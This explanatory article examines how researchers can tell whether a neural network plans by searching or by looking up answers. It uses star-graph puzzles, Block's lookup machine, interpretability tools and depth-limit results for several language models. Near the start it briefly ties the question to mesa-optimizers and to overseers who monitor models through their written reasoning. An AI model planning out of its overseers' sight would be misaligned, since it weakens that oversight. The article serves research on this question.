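# How to tell whether an AI model searches for its answers or looks them up

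## What is the difference between searching for an answer and looking it up?

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing an action based on what it leads to later. A route planner, a chess program and a language model scheduling a week of deliveries all face this kind of problem, because whether the first step is good depends on the steps that come after it. A computer can search for a good first step by working through possible continuations when asked, or it can look one up by applying a stored rule or answer, without working through any continuations. The two methods often give the same output, but you can tell which one an ordinary program uses by reading its code.

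Nobody writes the method that a neural network uses. A training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs fit its training examples. Researchers then have to infer the method from the network's answers or from measurements of its insides. The difference between search and lookup matters partly because search tends to carry over to unfamiliar problems, as Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) gave another reason, that people who oversee AI systems by reading their written reasoning need to know how much planning a model can do without writing any of it down.

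### The parts of a planning problem

A *state* is a full description of a situation at one moment, such as the position of every chess piece and whose turn it is. An *action* turns one state into another. A *goal* is a test that a state passes or fails, such as checkmate or arrival at an address. A *transition model* is stored knowledge of which state each action leads to from a given state. Researchers also use the term *world model* for an internal representation of the state of a board, map or situation. This term is looser, because a system can keep track of where the pieces are without being able to compute where they would be after a move.

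A system does *runtime search* when, while answering, it generates possible sequences of future steps, evaluates them, and chooses its answer by comparing them. *Look-ahead* only requires computing the consequences of at least one such sequence, and it becomes search once the system compares several. The *look-ahead depth* of a problem is the number of future steps a solver must consider to identify the right first step.

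A *lookup table* is the opposite extreme from search and stores a separate answer for every possible input. A *heuristic* needs less storage. It is a stored rule that maps features of the present problem to an answer without computing any future state, such as the beginner's rule in chess of taking any undefended piece.

It also matters whether a language model plans in the text it writes or inside a single *forward pass*, which is one run of the network from input to output through a fixed number of layers. The model makes one pass for each token (a word or piece of a word) it emits, so it can write out its intermediate steps over many passes. A text that records a search, including the rejected options, is a *search trace*. Inside a single pass, the number of layers limits how many steps can follow one another.

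### The star-graph puzzle

Bachmann and Nagarajan devised a small planning puzzle for *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024), and Xu and colleagues later cut it down to a single decision. A source node has k branches, each a chain of m further nodes. The target is the end of one branch, and the model must name the first node on the way there. Take k = 2 and m = 3, with 5 as the source and 3 as the target:

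```
5 → 7 → 4 → 3
5 → 2 → 6 → 1
```

The model receives a shuffled list of edges (the links between neighbouring nodes) instead of this picture. Here the list is 4→3, 2→6, 5→7, 6→1, 7→4, 5→2, followed by the source and the target. The labels are random and the branches are equally long, so nodes 7 and 2 can't be told apart by looking at them alone. The right answer is 7.

A solver can work backwards from the target, 3. The edge 4→3 leads to 3, 7→4 leads to 4, and 5→7 leads to 7. Since 5 is the source, the first step is 7. A solver can also work forwards along both branches at once, reaching 7 and 2, then 4 and 6, then 3 and 1. The branch that began with 7 reaches the target. Xu and colleagues count m sequential steps in either direction, but working forwards requires tracking all k branches in parallel, and following them one at a time can take up to k × m steps. They consider tracing back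 the most efficient strategy. With only two branches, a solver can also use elimination, following one branch and choosing the other if the first ends in the wrong place.

Of these, only the forward method that compares branches is clearly runtime search. Tracing back is look-ahead, because it computes states further along the route, each from the one before. But it follows a single path, so it has no branches to compare. A network could therefore solve star graphs perfectly without searching in the strict sense.

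A lookup table would need an entry for every input. Reordering the seven labels and six edges of the puzzle above gives 7! × 6!, or 3,628,800, versions, which a computer can easily store. At k = 5 and m = 5, the labels alone allow more than 10²⁵ puzzles, too many for any network to store the answers. Xu and colleagues also removed every training puzzle that matched a test puzzle, so a table filled during training would have no entries for the test puzzles.

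Shortcuts are harder to exclude. One is the rule "name the node next to the target". If the branches have length m = 2, say 5→7→3 and 5→2→1, and the target is 3, the rule gives 7, which is the right answer. The rule always works at this length because the only node between source and target is the first step, and applying the rule takes just one match in the edge list. Xu and colleagues left m = 2 out of their tests for this reason. They point out that it can be solved by induction heads, common circuits in language models that find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what stood beside it. At m = 3 the rule always fails; in the example it gives 4, which isn't next to the source.

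Naming any neighbour of the source is right one time in k, whatever the length of the branches. Chance level is therefore 1/k, and Xu and colleagues rescale accuracy to allow for it:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

A model that is always correct has a skill of 1, and one that guesses at random has a skill of 0. A model that is correct 70% of the time has a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten.

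Even in a puzzle this simple, the boundary between searching and looking up isn't perfectly sharp. A network trained only on m = 3 could learn the fixed rule "take the node two before the target". It would still have to find node 4 to find node 7, so it would be computing a future state, but the procedure would fail at m = 4.

### Between a table and a search

Most working systems fall somewhere between searching and looking up. A *value function* maps a state, or a state and an action, to a number that estimates how well things are likely to turn out. In the puzzle above, it would give 7 a high number and 2 a low one. It is a kind of heuristic, although finding the numbers may have taken a lot of search.

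The best-known example comes from chess. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish 16, a search-based chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from ten million online games. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each move, producing 15.3 billion estimates in roughly 8,864 days of computing time. The researchers then trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to output the estimates directly. Training a network to output what a search would have recommended is called *amortized planning*, because the computation for searching is done as part of training. The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans, which the researchers considered grandmaster level.

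A *policy* is a mapping from states to actions, and Ruoss and colleagues built policies in three ways. One network takes a position and outputs a move. Another scores each legal move, and ordinary code picks the move with the highest score. The third scores positions, so the code must first play out each legal move (one application of a transition model) and then pick the move that leads to the worst position for the opponent. With both scoring networks, the comparison of alternatives is visible because it happens in code outside the network.

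*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay from the AI company Conjecture, separates direct optimizers, which select actions by assessing particular trajectories, from amortized ones, which learn a mapping from inputs to solutions. This distinction helps explain where the training signal comes from, but a learned mapping could work in any way internally. If a search program labels a set of star graphs and a network trains on the labels, the network may learn shortcuts or it may learn to trace the path back. Ruoss and colleagues can rule out a lookup table, since almost every game soon reaches positions that were absent from training, and only 1.33% of the positions in their chess-puzzle test had appeared there. Their network could still be using anything from a large stock of heuristics to an internal search.

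A network might also hold *cached predictions* of future states, having learned from experience which states tend to follow the present one. Its activations (the numbers it computes at each layer) would then contain these predictions even though it hasn't used a transition model to work them out.

Search almost always relies on heuristics. In chess, for example, no program can follow every line to the end. The route-finding algorithm A* uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide which path to extend next. Monte Carlo tree search grows a tree of possible continuations, guided by estimates of how promising a move or position is. The engines AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero get those estimates from neural networks. Ruoss and colleagues ran both engines with and without tree search. AlphaZero's value network earned a tournament rating of 1992 alone and 2470 with 400 simulations of tree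 search, while Leela's rating rose from 2418 to 2858. Search therefore added 440 to 480 rating points to a stored evaluation that already plays well.

### The dispute over what counts as search

Much of the argument about search inside networks goes back to a definition by Hubinger and colleagues. They call a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. They call a trained network that fits this definition a *mesa-optimizer*. The definition depends on how a system works internally, not on how it behaves. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because only its designer did any searching. A model that learns the output for each input independently, as a lookup table does, can never be an optimizer in this sense.

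They also give a rough account of when training would favour search over heuristics. Suppose training has P bits of optimization to spend, where one bit halves the set of options. The environment contains N situations, each of which needs its own policy. A network that can apply x bits of search whenever it meets a situation costs f(x) bits to find, and whatever is left goes into tuning stored rules, spread over all N situations. Each situation then receives

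(P − f(x)) / N + x

and training should settle on the x that makes this largest. With made-up numbers, let P be 1,000 and let 10 bits of search cost 200. If there are two situations, stored rules alone give each of them 500 bits and the searching network gives 410, so heuristics win. With a hundred situations it is 10 against 18, and search wins. The authors call this a toy model. They add that pressure for short running time should push the other way, towards rules worked out in advance.

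By the same reasoning, they thought it plausible that a plain network trained to play chess well would have to learn something like an internal tree search. Ruoss and colleagues have since trained networks that play well without an external tree search. Either these networks do some search within their layers, or heuristics work better in chess than the 2019 paper suggested, and we can't tell which from playing strength alone.

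Evan Hubinger defended the definition in an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021). He wanted to be able to ask how likely a training process is to produce an optimizer, and he thought that would be hard without specifying what an optimizer looks like inside, which a definition based on behaviour doesn't do.

Others found the 2019 definition too narrow. Abram Demski, in *Selection vs Control*, separates selection, which can try many options and get feedback on each, from control, which can take only one path and has to make it a good one. The 2019 definition covers only selection. It excludes a guided missile that tracks its target with a simple world model and steers by formula, as well as thermostats and plants, whose exclusion seems harmless. A chess program is a controller in the game it plays and a selector in the tree it builds before each move. Demski describes selection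 and control as two clusters and admits to having no precise statement of the distinction. *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, another forum post, argues that humans wouldn't qualify because most of their optimizing is implicit, although Hubinger and colleagues use humans as their leading example. This objection is reasonable if the definition requires an explicit objective for every decision, but weaker if it only requires that people sometimes deliberate.

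In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) raise a more awkward objection for anyone examining a network. They write that people agree that A* and Monte Carlo tree search are search but disagree about evolution and gradient descent (the procedure that trains networks), so the general idea isn't clear. People seldom search by listing candidate solutions. A chess master sees a group of pawns as one unit, and may look through threats to answer where a beginner looks through moves. A network that did the same could be searching without containing anything an observer would recognise as a candidate move. Transformers add further difficulties. Information passes only upwards through the layers, which puts a hard cap on the number of sequential steps, and the layers don't share weights, so training has to learn a repeated subroutine separately at each layer that uses it.

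*Searching for Searching for Search*, a reply drafted mostly in 2022, tries to define search in general. It lists ten substeps, including generating, evaluating, comparing, merging and eliminating options. The resulting definition covers actions, intermediate points and outcomes, considered singly or in groups and refined over any number of rounds until one action remains. The reply calls this definition "useless" because it gives no guidance on what to look for in a network, and proposes looking for single substeps, which have tighter definitions.

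At least for experimental work, it seems better to ask whether a network generates and compares future states than whether it searches. The first question has a fairly definite meaning, while people use "search" for too many different things to agree on what the second means. But a negative result is only weak evidence that the network doesn't search, because a network can fail every test for candidate future states and still be searching over threats.

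### Four requirements for runtime search

Taken apart in this way, the definition of runtime search makes four demands that an experiment can check one at a time.

1. The network represents future states.
2. Its answer depends on those representations.
3. It produces them by applying a transition model.
4. It compares alternatives.

In the star graph, the first requirement means that the activations represent node 4 as a node on the route ahead, in addition to its appearance in the edge list. The second means that changing this representation changes the answer. The third means that the network obtained 4 and then 7 by following edges. The input supplies the edges, so the network has to store only the rule for using them, whereas in chess it would have to store how the pieces move. The fourth means that the network also represents the other branch and chooses between the two by comparing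 them.

| Method | Future states represented | Answer depends on them | Transition model applied | Alternatives compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | no | no | no | no |
| "Name the node next to the target" | no | no | no | no |
| Value function over first steps | no | no | no | yes |
| Cached predictions | yes | yes | no | possibly |
| Tracing back from the target | yes | yes | yes | no |
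| Following all branches forwards | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Any system that scores its options and picks the best one is comparing them, even if it doesn't represent future states. A network can also meet the first two requirements by recall alone, so evidence that it represents the future and uses it doesn't show that it worked the future out.

### Tools for looking inside a network

None of these requirements is visible in the answers. Researchers test them on the activations, mostly with four tools.

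A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a given fact from a network's activations. To test for node 4, researchers would run the network on thousands of star graphs, record the activations at some layer, and train the probe to output the middle node of the correct branch. If the probe succeeds on new puzzles, the activations contain that information in a form a simple classifier can read, but the network may not use it. NicholasKees and janus give the example of probes that read "king safety" from AlphaZero. Such a probe may instead be detecting the number of pieces on the board, which is correlated with king safety. In puzzles like the star graph, the input contains everything needed for the solution, so a probe with enough capacity could trace the path itself. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and compare them with probes on an untrained network. If a probe fails, the network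 may still hold the fact in a format that this kind of probe can't read.

*Activation patching* replaces part of a network's activations with those from another input, to measure how much the output depends on that part. For example, we can run the puzzle once with 3 as its target and once with 1, then copy one layer's activations from the second run into the first. If the answer changes from 7 to 2, that layer carries something the answer depends on, which could be the middle node, the target's label or the finished answer. A better choice of second puzzle narrows this down. Suppose its branches are 5→7→6→3 and 5→2→4→1 and its target is again 3, so that the right answer is 7 in both runs and only the middle nodes have swapped places. We then copy the part that seems to hold the middle node from the second run into the first. A network that traces back would continue from 6 along the first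 puzzle's edges, follow 2→6 back to 2, and answer 2. Neither run gives that answer on its own, so the patch can't have copied over a finished answer. A patch that changes nothing is weaker evidence, because another part of the network may hold a copy of the same information.

*Ablation* removes or zeroes a component to see how the output changes. Suppose a network solves two-branch puzzles perfectly, but its accuracy drops to 50% without one attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in the input), though it still always names a neighbour of the source. The head then matters for choosing the branch but isn't needed to identify the source's neighbours. This result doesn't show what the head computes. It may also overstate the head's role if later layers fail simply because they receive activations unlike any in training. Backup components can hide the head's role by compensating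 for its absence.

*Steering* adds a chosen direction to a network's activations to change what it does. For example, one could average the activations over puzzles whose route runs through node 6, subtract the average for routes through node 4, add the difference during a new puzzle, and check whether the answer moves to the branch that contains 6. If it does, the direction is enough to shift the output, but the network may never use that direction without the intervention, and a strong enough push can change an answer through some unrelated mechanism. NicholasKees and janus doubt that such edits can be clean, and ask what it would mean to make a network register the king as safe without disturbing everything else related to the king. A more ambitious use of steering, *retargeting*, changes the goal of a computation while leaving the rest of it in place. In the star graph, that would mean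 replacing the internal record of target 3 with target 1 without changing the edges. A network that traces back from the target should then answer 2.

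## Can questions and answers alone show that a model searches?

Suppose a model solves all thousand planning puzzles that a tester gives it. A table listing the answer to each puzzle would do just as well. Whoever filled in the table would need to know the questions beforehand, unless the table were large enough to hold an answer to every question the tester might ask. So for any finite test there is a table that passes it. Philosophers worked out many of the implications while arguing about the Turing test, in which a judge holds a typed conversation and tries to tell whether the other party is a person or a machine.

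### Block's machine

The best-known version of the argument is in the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block argues against the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He describes a machine that has this capacity but, he thinks, no intelligence.

Block imagines a machine that holds an hour-long conversation by looking up its replies. Programmers start with every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour, an enormous but finite number. They keep only the strings that read as conversations in which the second speaker always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would, and record them on tape. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge types C, the machine finds the strings that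 begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up. A second version merges the shared openings into a tree, with one stored reply to each remark. Block calls this version a "tree-searcher", but it only finds its place in a stored conversation and never works out where a reply might lead.

He also gives an example from chess in which Jones plays brilliantly without considering any moves. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against the first and White against the second, and relays each one's moves to the other.

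Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. A reply to him, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. This dispute matters less for search. Runtime search is an inner process by definition, so the tape machine doesn't search at runtime, however well it talks.

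### What a finite experiment leaves open

Edward Moore had already proved a more general result in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). A sequential machine has a finite number of internal states, and each input moves it from one state to another and yields an output. The experimenter can send inputs and read outputs but can't look inside the machine. Moore showed that after any finite experiment, some other machine would have given the same outputs but would behave differently later. If the experiment took 1,000 inputs, for example, the other machine could be the original with an added counter that changes its answers from input 1,001 onwards.

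The counter needs extra states, though, so an experimenter who knows that the machine has too few can rule it out. More generally, if two machines have t states between them and ever give different answers, they do so on some sequence of at most t − 1 inputs. We can see this by grouping the states by the outputs they would give over the next input, then over the next two, and so on. If an extra input splits no group, no later input will either. Since t states can form at most t groups, the splitting stops after at most t − 1 inputs. A finite test can therefore show whether two machines with limited memory behave alike.

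That test may still be too long to run. A machine with about 50 states can behave correctly except after one sequence of 50 yes-or-no inputs, like a combination lock, and there are about 10¹⁵ sequences to try. Even a complete test would only establish which outputs follow which inputs. In the star graph, tracing back from the target gives the same answer on every puzzle as searching forwards along all the branches, so we can't distinguish the two methods by their answers, however many puzzles we use.

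### The reply from size

The obvious objection to Block's machine is its size. Block takes an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words and supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. A conversation of 100 sentences then gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. That seems a fair philosophical answer, but it doesn't help someone testing an actual network. Turing may have rejected table machines because of practical limits on storage, according to Copeland's reading of a 1952 broadcast, reported in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*.

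In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque moved the argument from conversation to arithmetic, where the right answers aren't in dispute. Someone who can't add sits in a room and receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on down to twenty levels. The person uses the first number to choose a chapter, the second to choose a section, and so on until they reach the sum. This gives the right answer without any adding. But Book A needs 10²⁰⁰ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the universe, which Levesque puts at about 10¹⁰⁰ and which is usually estimated at nearer 10⁸⁰. A partial book wouldn't work either, because one with 10²⁰ entries would have only a 1 in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of containing a randomly chosen list.

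Book B is a pamphlet with a 10 × 10 table of single-digit sums and three procedures built on it. One adds a digit to a running total, one totals a column of twenty digits, and one works through the columns from right to left, carrying as it goes. Levesque argues that a person who follows Book B really is adding, even if they have never heard of addition.

The amount of stored data doesn't by itself determine whether a method is just lookup. Book C comes with a device that stores the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers, 10²⁰ entries, and the person uses it to work through the list one number at a time. Levesque counts this as addition too, in base 10¹⁰ instead of base 10. But if the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, a person using the same device would just be looking up the answer. The same table can therefore be the whole of one method and part of another, much as AlphaZero's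 value network can pick moves on its own or guide a tree search. Levesque counts a procedure as addition if it breaks the problem into parts in a way that easily extends to longer lists.

### Counting star graphs

The same kind of count works for planning puzzles. A star graph with two branches of three nodes has seven nodes including the source. If its labels come from a set of 100, the number of distinct puzzles is

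100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96 × 95 × 94 ≈ 8.07 × 10¹³

even if we ignore the order of the edges. Each answer is worth one bit, because the solver only has to choose between the source's two neighbours. A full table therefore takes about 8 × 10¹³ bits, or ten terabytes. One large hard disk could hold it, so physics doesn't exclude this table as it excludes Book A.

The size of a small network does. Take a network with 1.6 million parameters (another name for its weights), each stored in 32 bits. Together they hold at most 51.2 million bits, even if the network spends nothing on the machinery for reading its own table. That is enough for about one puzzle in 1.6 million. If the table covers a share c of the puzzles and the network guesses on the rest, its accuracy is

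c + (1 − c)/2

and its skill, the accuracy rescaled to allow for guessing, is exactly c. Here the accuracy would be 50.00003%.

The 32 bits are an upper limit, and a network may store much less. Researchers can measure the real capacity by training a network on randomly chosen answers, which no rule can compress, and counting how many it retains. But star-graph answers aren't random, and a few lines of code can produce all of them. A small network that solves these puzzles must have learned something far shorter than the table, but the count doesn't show what it learned.

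Testing larger models requires larger puzzles. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters could hold a fifth of the ten-terabyte table, so its parameter count alone is a much weaker argument against memorization. Puzzles with five branches of five nodes are too numerous for even this model to memorize.

### From a sample to a general ability

The count matters only if the network can solve these puzzles in general, and a tester sees only a sample. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Stuart Shieber (2007) explains how to infer a general ability from a sample. He grants that Block's machine is logically possible and asks what a judge could establish with a small, calculable chance of error. He models the test on the interactive proof from theoretical computer science, in which a verifier sends a prover randomly chosen challenges until luck is no longer a credible explanation for the prover's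 success.

He compares this to throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. The share of darts that land in the red is a rough estimate of how much of the board is red, and more darts make the estimate more reliable. If a system's true accuracy is below 50%, the probability that it gets more than 75% of k randomly drawn questions right is less than e^(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for a hundred questions and 1 in 10²⁷ for a thousand.

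Two-branch star graphs need a stricter threshold because guessing gives 50% accuracy. If a model's true accuracy is 90% or lower, the chance that it solves a hundred random puzzles in a row is at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, about 1 in 38,000. After a hundred such successes, we can be fairly confident that its accuracy is above 90%, which means a skill above 0.8. To match that, a table would need entries for more than 80% of the puzzles, over a million times what the small network can hold. A hundred questions and a parameter count are therefore enough to rule out a table. The questions must be drawn at random from the whole range, and a published benchmark that the model may have trained on doesn't qualify.

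Shieber accordingly changes the definition that Block attacked, so that the system must be able to respond sensibly without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block had anticipated this change and considered it a surrender, because a condition on storage is a condition on what happens inside the system. Shieber thinks a judge can establish from outside that the system meets the condition, given very weak assumptions about what is physically possible. The supplement to his *There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines* (2014), *Calculating the critical Turing Test length*, derives the longest test a memorizing machine could pass from the radius of its storage and the density of information in space and time. His *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) gives the limit as no more than a few seconds.

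For a 1.6-million-parameter network, the parameter count limits how many answers it could store, and the physics is irrelevant. Block has a point here, because the parameter count is a fact about the network's insides, although a very modest one. If a developer publishes neither a model's size nor its training data, an outside tester has to guess how much the model could store and what it could have seen in training.

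### Compact rivals

This counting doesn't rule out a small set of rules. Block suggests a hybrid machine with relatively few stored trees and a "bag of tricks" of the kind used in ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist. ELIZA took about two hundred lines of code and ranked keywords, with "father" above "everybody", so a user who typed that her father was afraid of everybody would get a stock question about her father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

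Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, tries to exclude such hybrids from the debate with a ground rule that the table program must be exhaustive and can't rely on "some vaguely imagined set of tricks". This makes sense if the argument is about tables. But for a trained network, a set of tricks is a serious possibility and an exhaustive table rarely is.

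Another of his rules forbids a table made by sentient beings who act out every possible response. A similar rule for planning would forbid filling a table by running a search for each entry, but that rule is unnecessary. Those searches happen before anyone asks a question, so the table is an extreme case of amortized planning.

Levesque responds to the problem of tricks by claiming that any procedure that takes the numbers apart, uses no outside source of information and works for every list deserves to be called addition, however bizarre it is. There's no similar guarantee for search, because a short procedure, tracing back from the target, works for branches of any length without comparing alternatives. Ruling out a lookup table therefore shows only that a network computes something, either by search or by one of several procedures that need less computation.

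Some of these procedures need even fewer resources because they cover only part of the range. The rule "take the node two before the target" solves all 8 × 10¹³ puzzles in the count above, so no number of three-node puzzles can exclude it. To exclude a compact rule, a tester has to think of it first and then find puzzles where it fails, and there may always be another rule that nobody has thought of. So it's more useful to ask which alternatives to search a test excludes, given stated limits on memory, time and training data, than whether the test proves search.

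### Evidence that answers lack

*Held-out inputs*, such as the test puzzles that Xu and colleagues kept out of training, let us use the training data to set a limit on what a model could have stored. If a network trained on ten million of the seven-node star graphs, a table filled during training would cover about one puzzle in eight million, and none of the held-out ones. This argument doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so it also applies to models large enough to hold a full table.

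A network might still reuse the answer to the most similar puzzle it has seen, but this doesn't help much in star graphs. In the puzzle with branches 5→7→4→3 and 5→2→6→1 and target 3, swapping the last nodes of the two branches changes only two edges, but it changes the answer from 7 to 2. Reusing answers is likely to work better in ordinary language tasks, where small changes in wording often don't change the answer. Held-out puzzles of the same length also can't rule out a rule like "take the node two before the target", because the rule solves them too, so testers have to change the problem itself.

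Limits on a model's computing time are mostly evidence against search, while limits on its memory are evidence against a lookup table. A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average, so there are roughly 35¹⁰, or 2.8 × 10¹⁵, ways to play the next ten moves, counting both sides. A network that performs a hundred billion operations per answer can't examine them one by one, but it could still be following a few promising lines.

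*Response time* can also be evidence of step-by-step computation. A program that works through a route one node at a time takes longer on longer routes, while a lookup table takes about the same time whether the question is easy or hard. But a slow reply proves little, since a program can look up its answer and then wait. Timing doesn't help within a single forward pass of an ordinary transformer, because easy and hard puzzles of the same length go through the same layers. The relevant measures for such a model are the number of layers and, if it writes out its reasoning, the number of tokens it needs.

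The tester also has to know whether the answers come from the model itself or from outside help. Levesque doesn't let the person in his room phone a friend or use a calculator. A language model that can call a chess engine is much like Jones with his two grandmasters, and its moves may be evidence only about the engine.

*Internal access* lets researchers run experiments that they can't run by asking questions. They can put a network into a state that no input would produce, and two procedures that agree on every puzzle may then give different answers. For example, if researchers replace the middle node 4 with 6 in the original puzzle, a network that traces back should answer 2. A network that follows both branches forwards would instead go from 7 to 6 to 1 on one branch, reach 1 on the other as well, and reach 3 on neither.

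## How does accuracy change as a problem needs more steps of look-ahead?

In a star graph, we can lengthen the planning problem by adding a node to every branch and leaving everything else the same. We can then plot skill against the number of steps, m. A lookup table, a heuristic and look-ahead should each give a different curve.

If a model looks up its answers in a table, its accuracy depends on how often each case came up in training, and depth matters only because it makes each case rarer. With two branches and 100 possible labels, going from m = 3 to m = 4 adds two nodes and multiplies the number of possible puzzles by 93 × 92, or 8,556. A table filled from the same number of training puzzles therefore covers a far smaller share of the longer ones. On held-out puzzles, the table has zero skill at every depth.

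A shallow heuristic's accuracy falls to chance or below once the cue it relies on is gone. For example, the rule "name the node next to the target" does worse than chance from m = 3 onwards.

A model that can look ahead only a limited number of steps should succeed on problems up to some depth and fail on deeper ones. The number of layers may set this limit. A survey, *Opening the Black Box* (2026), reports that models with too few layers fail on some questions that chain several facts. But one layer can handle more than one step. In a transformer constructed for *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026), each added layer doubles the distance over which the network can tell whether one node leads to another. If that distance starts at one step, three added layers extend it to eight steps and five extend it to 32.

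Accuracy can also fall gradually. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, accuracy on a problem that needs m steps is pᵐ. With p = 0.9, it would be 73% at three steps and 48% at seven.

### The Clever Hans cheat

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained networks to write out the whole path through a star graph, and the networks failed completely. They propose that the cause is *teacher forcing*, the usual way of training language models, in which the network predicts each token from the correct preceding text, even if it would have written something else. Take the path 5→7→4→3. The network first receives the edge list, the target and the source 5, and should predict 7. It then also receives 7 and should predict 4, and then also receives 4 and should predict 3. Once it has been given 7, it can predict 4 without knowing the target, by finding the edge that starts with 7 and copying the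 other end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer.

The cheat takes care of every node except the first, so the network can learn to plan only from the first node. Suppose that finding it takes m lookups in a row, and that training has to find the right operation for each lookup among C candidates. There are Cᵐ combinations, and a single wrong operation can spoil the answer, so a combination that is nearly right earns no partial credit. For example, if C were 10, there would be 1,000 combinations at m = 3 and 10,000 at m = 4. However, Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that if a network is already inclined to repeat the same operation at every step, there are only C possibilities to try, no matter how long the path is.

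They tested a small transformer trained from scratch, the pretrained language model GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a recurrent network. Each trained on up to 200,000 puzzles and was then tested on new puzzles of the same shape. The networks got 48.5% to 49.8% of the shorter paths right with two branches, 19.1% to 20.2% with five, and 8.1% to 10.3% with ten, all close to the chance level of 1/k, where k is the number of branches. To check for the cheat, they supplied a randomly chosen neighbour of the source as the first node. On graphs with up to ten branches, the networks followed that branch to its end at least 95.9% of the time, whether or not it led to the target.

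Changing the training made the same puzzles solvable. When GPT-2 Large learned to write the path backwards from the target, which takes one lookup per node, it scored at least 99.6% on every graph. Another variant replaced the correct path in the input with uninformative tokens, which made the cheat impossible. GPT-2 Large then got 99.0% of the five-branch puzzles right, although the networks trained from scratch still failed on almost every graph. GPT-2 Large had to work out the path without seeing any of it, so it is capable of look-ahead that it doesn't learn from ordinary training. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) also attributes the failure to optimization under the next-token objective. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) compared several training objectives on star graphs, and only the model that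 learned to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved the largest graph perfectly.

GPT-2 Large did poorly even when it couldn't use the cheat. Bachmann and Nagarajan also trained it to predict only the first node, and it got 50.2% right with two branches and 18.9% with five. A year later, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) still listed it as an open question whether ordinary language models could learn the task through teacher forcing.

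### Training at a single depth

Xu and colleagues also asked only for the first node, but they started with shorter branches, at m = 3. Bachmann and Nagarajan count the source as part of the path, so the shortest branches in their main experiments had four nodes after it, or m = 4 in the notation used here. Xu and colleagues trained each model on puzzles of one depth. If it beat guessing, they reset it to its original weights before training it on the next depth, so that it couldn't build a long procedure from a short one. Saparov and colleagues allowed this by mixing depths in training, and their small transformers reached at least 15 steps.

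A model passes at a given depth if its skill is significantly above zero for at least one of five branch counts (2, 3, 4, 5 and 10). If it answers n of N puzzles correctly, the probability of doing at least that well by guessing is

P = Σ (from i = n to N) C(N, i) (1/k)ⁱ (1 − 1/k)ᴺ⁻ⁱ

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i puzzles out of N. Xu and colleagues require P to be at most 1 in 100,000. On 100 puzzles with ten branches, that takes 26 correct answers, or a skill of 0.178. With two branches it takes 72, or a skill of 0.44.

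| Model | Training puzzles per setting | Deepest m passed |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 8 layers | 100,000 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, three solved examples in the prompt | none | 7 |

The small transformer scored a skill of 1.00 at m = 3 with two to five branches, but about zero at m = 4. This fits the earlier failures, which were all at m = 4 or deeper. Increasing the number of layers from 8 to 16 or 32 didn't help.

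The model first learned to name any neighbour of the source, which brought its accuracy on new puzzles to 1/k. That accuracy then either jumped to near-perfect or stayed at 1/k while the model's fit to the training puzzles kept improving. When accuracy stayed at 1/k, the model was memorizing the training puzzles, and its results on new ones were what we'd expect from a lookup table.

The fine-tuned language models were also either nearly perfect or at chance, but in no regular pattern. At m = 5, GPT-4o solved puzzles with two, three, five and ten branches but was at chance with four (a skill of −0.05). Qwen 3-32B solved only those with four and five. A model that can handle ten branches presumably has the capacity for four, so luck in training probably plays a part. Training data also ranged from 100 to 10,000 puzzles per setting, and Xu and colleagues can't rule out that more data would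 raise the closed models' limit.

Graph size doesn't explain the failures. GPT-4o fails on a graph with two branches and m = 6, which has only 13 nodes, but succeeds on one with ten branches and m = 3, which has 31.

If the number of candidate procedures grows as Cᵐ, we'd expect much better models to handle only a few more steps. With ten candidates per step (C = 10), a model that could effectively try a thousand times as many combinations would get three steps further. This is consistent with the small gap between the small transformer and GPT-4o, though nobody has measured C.

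### Finding a procedure and carrying it out

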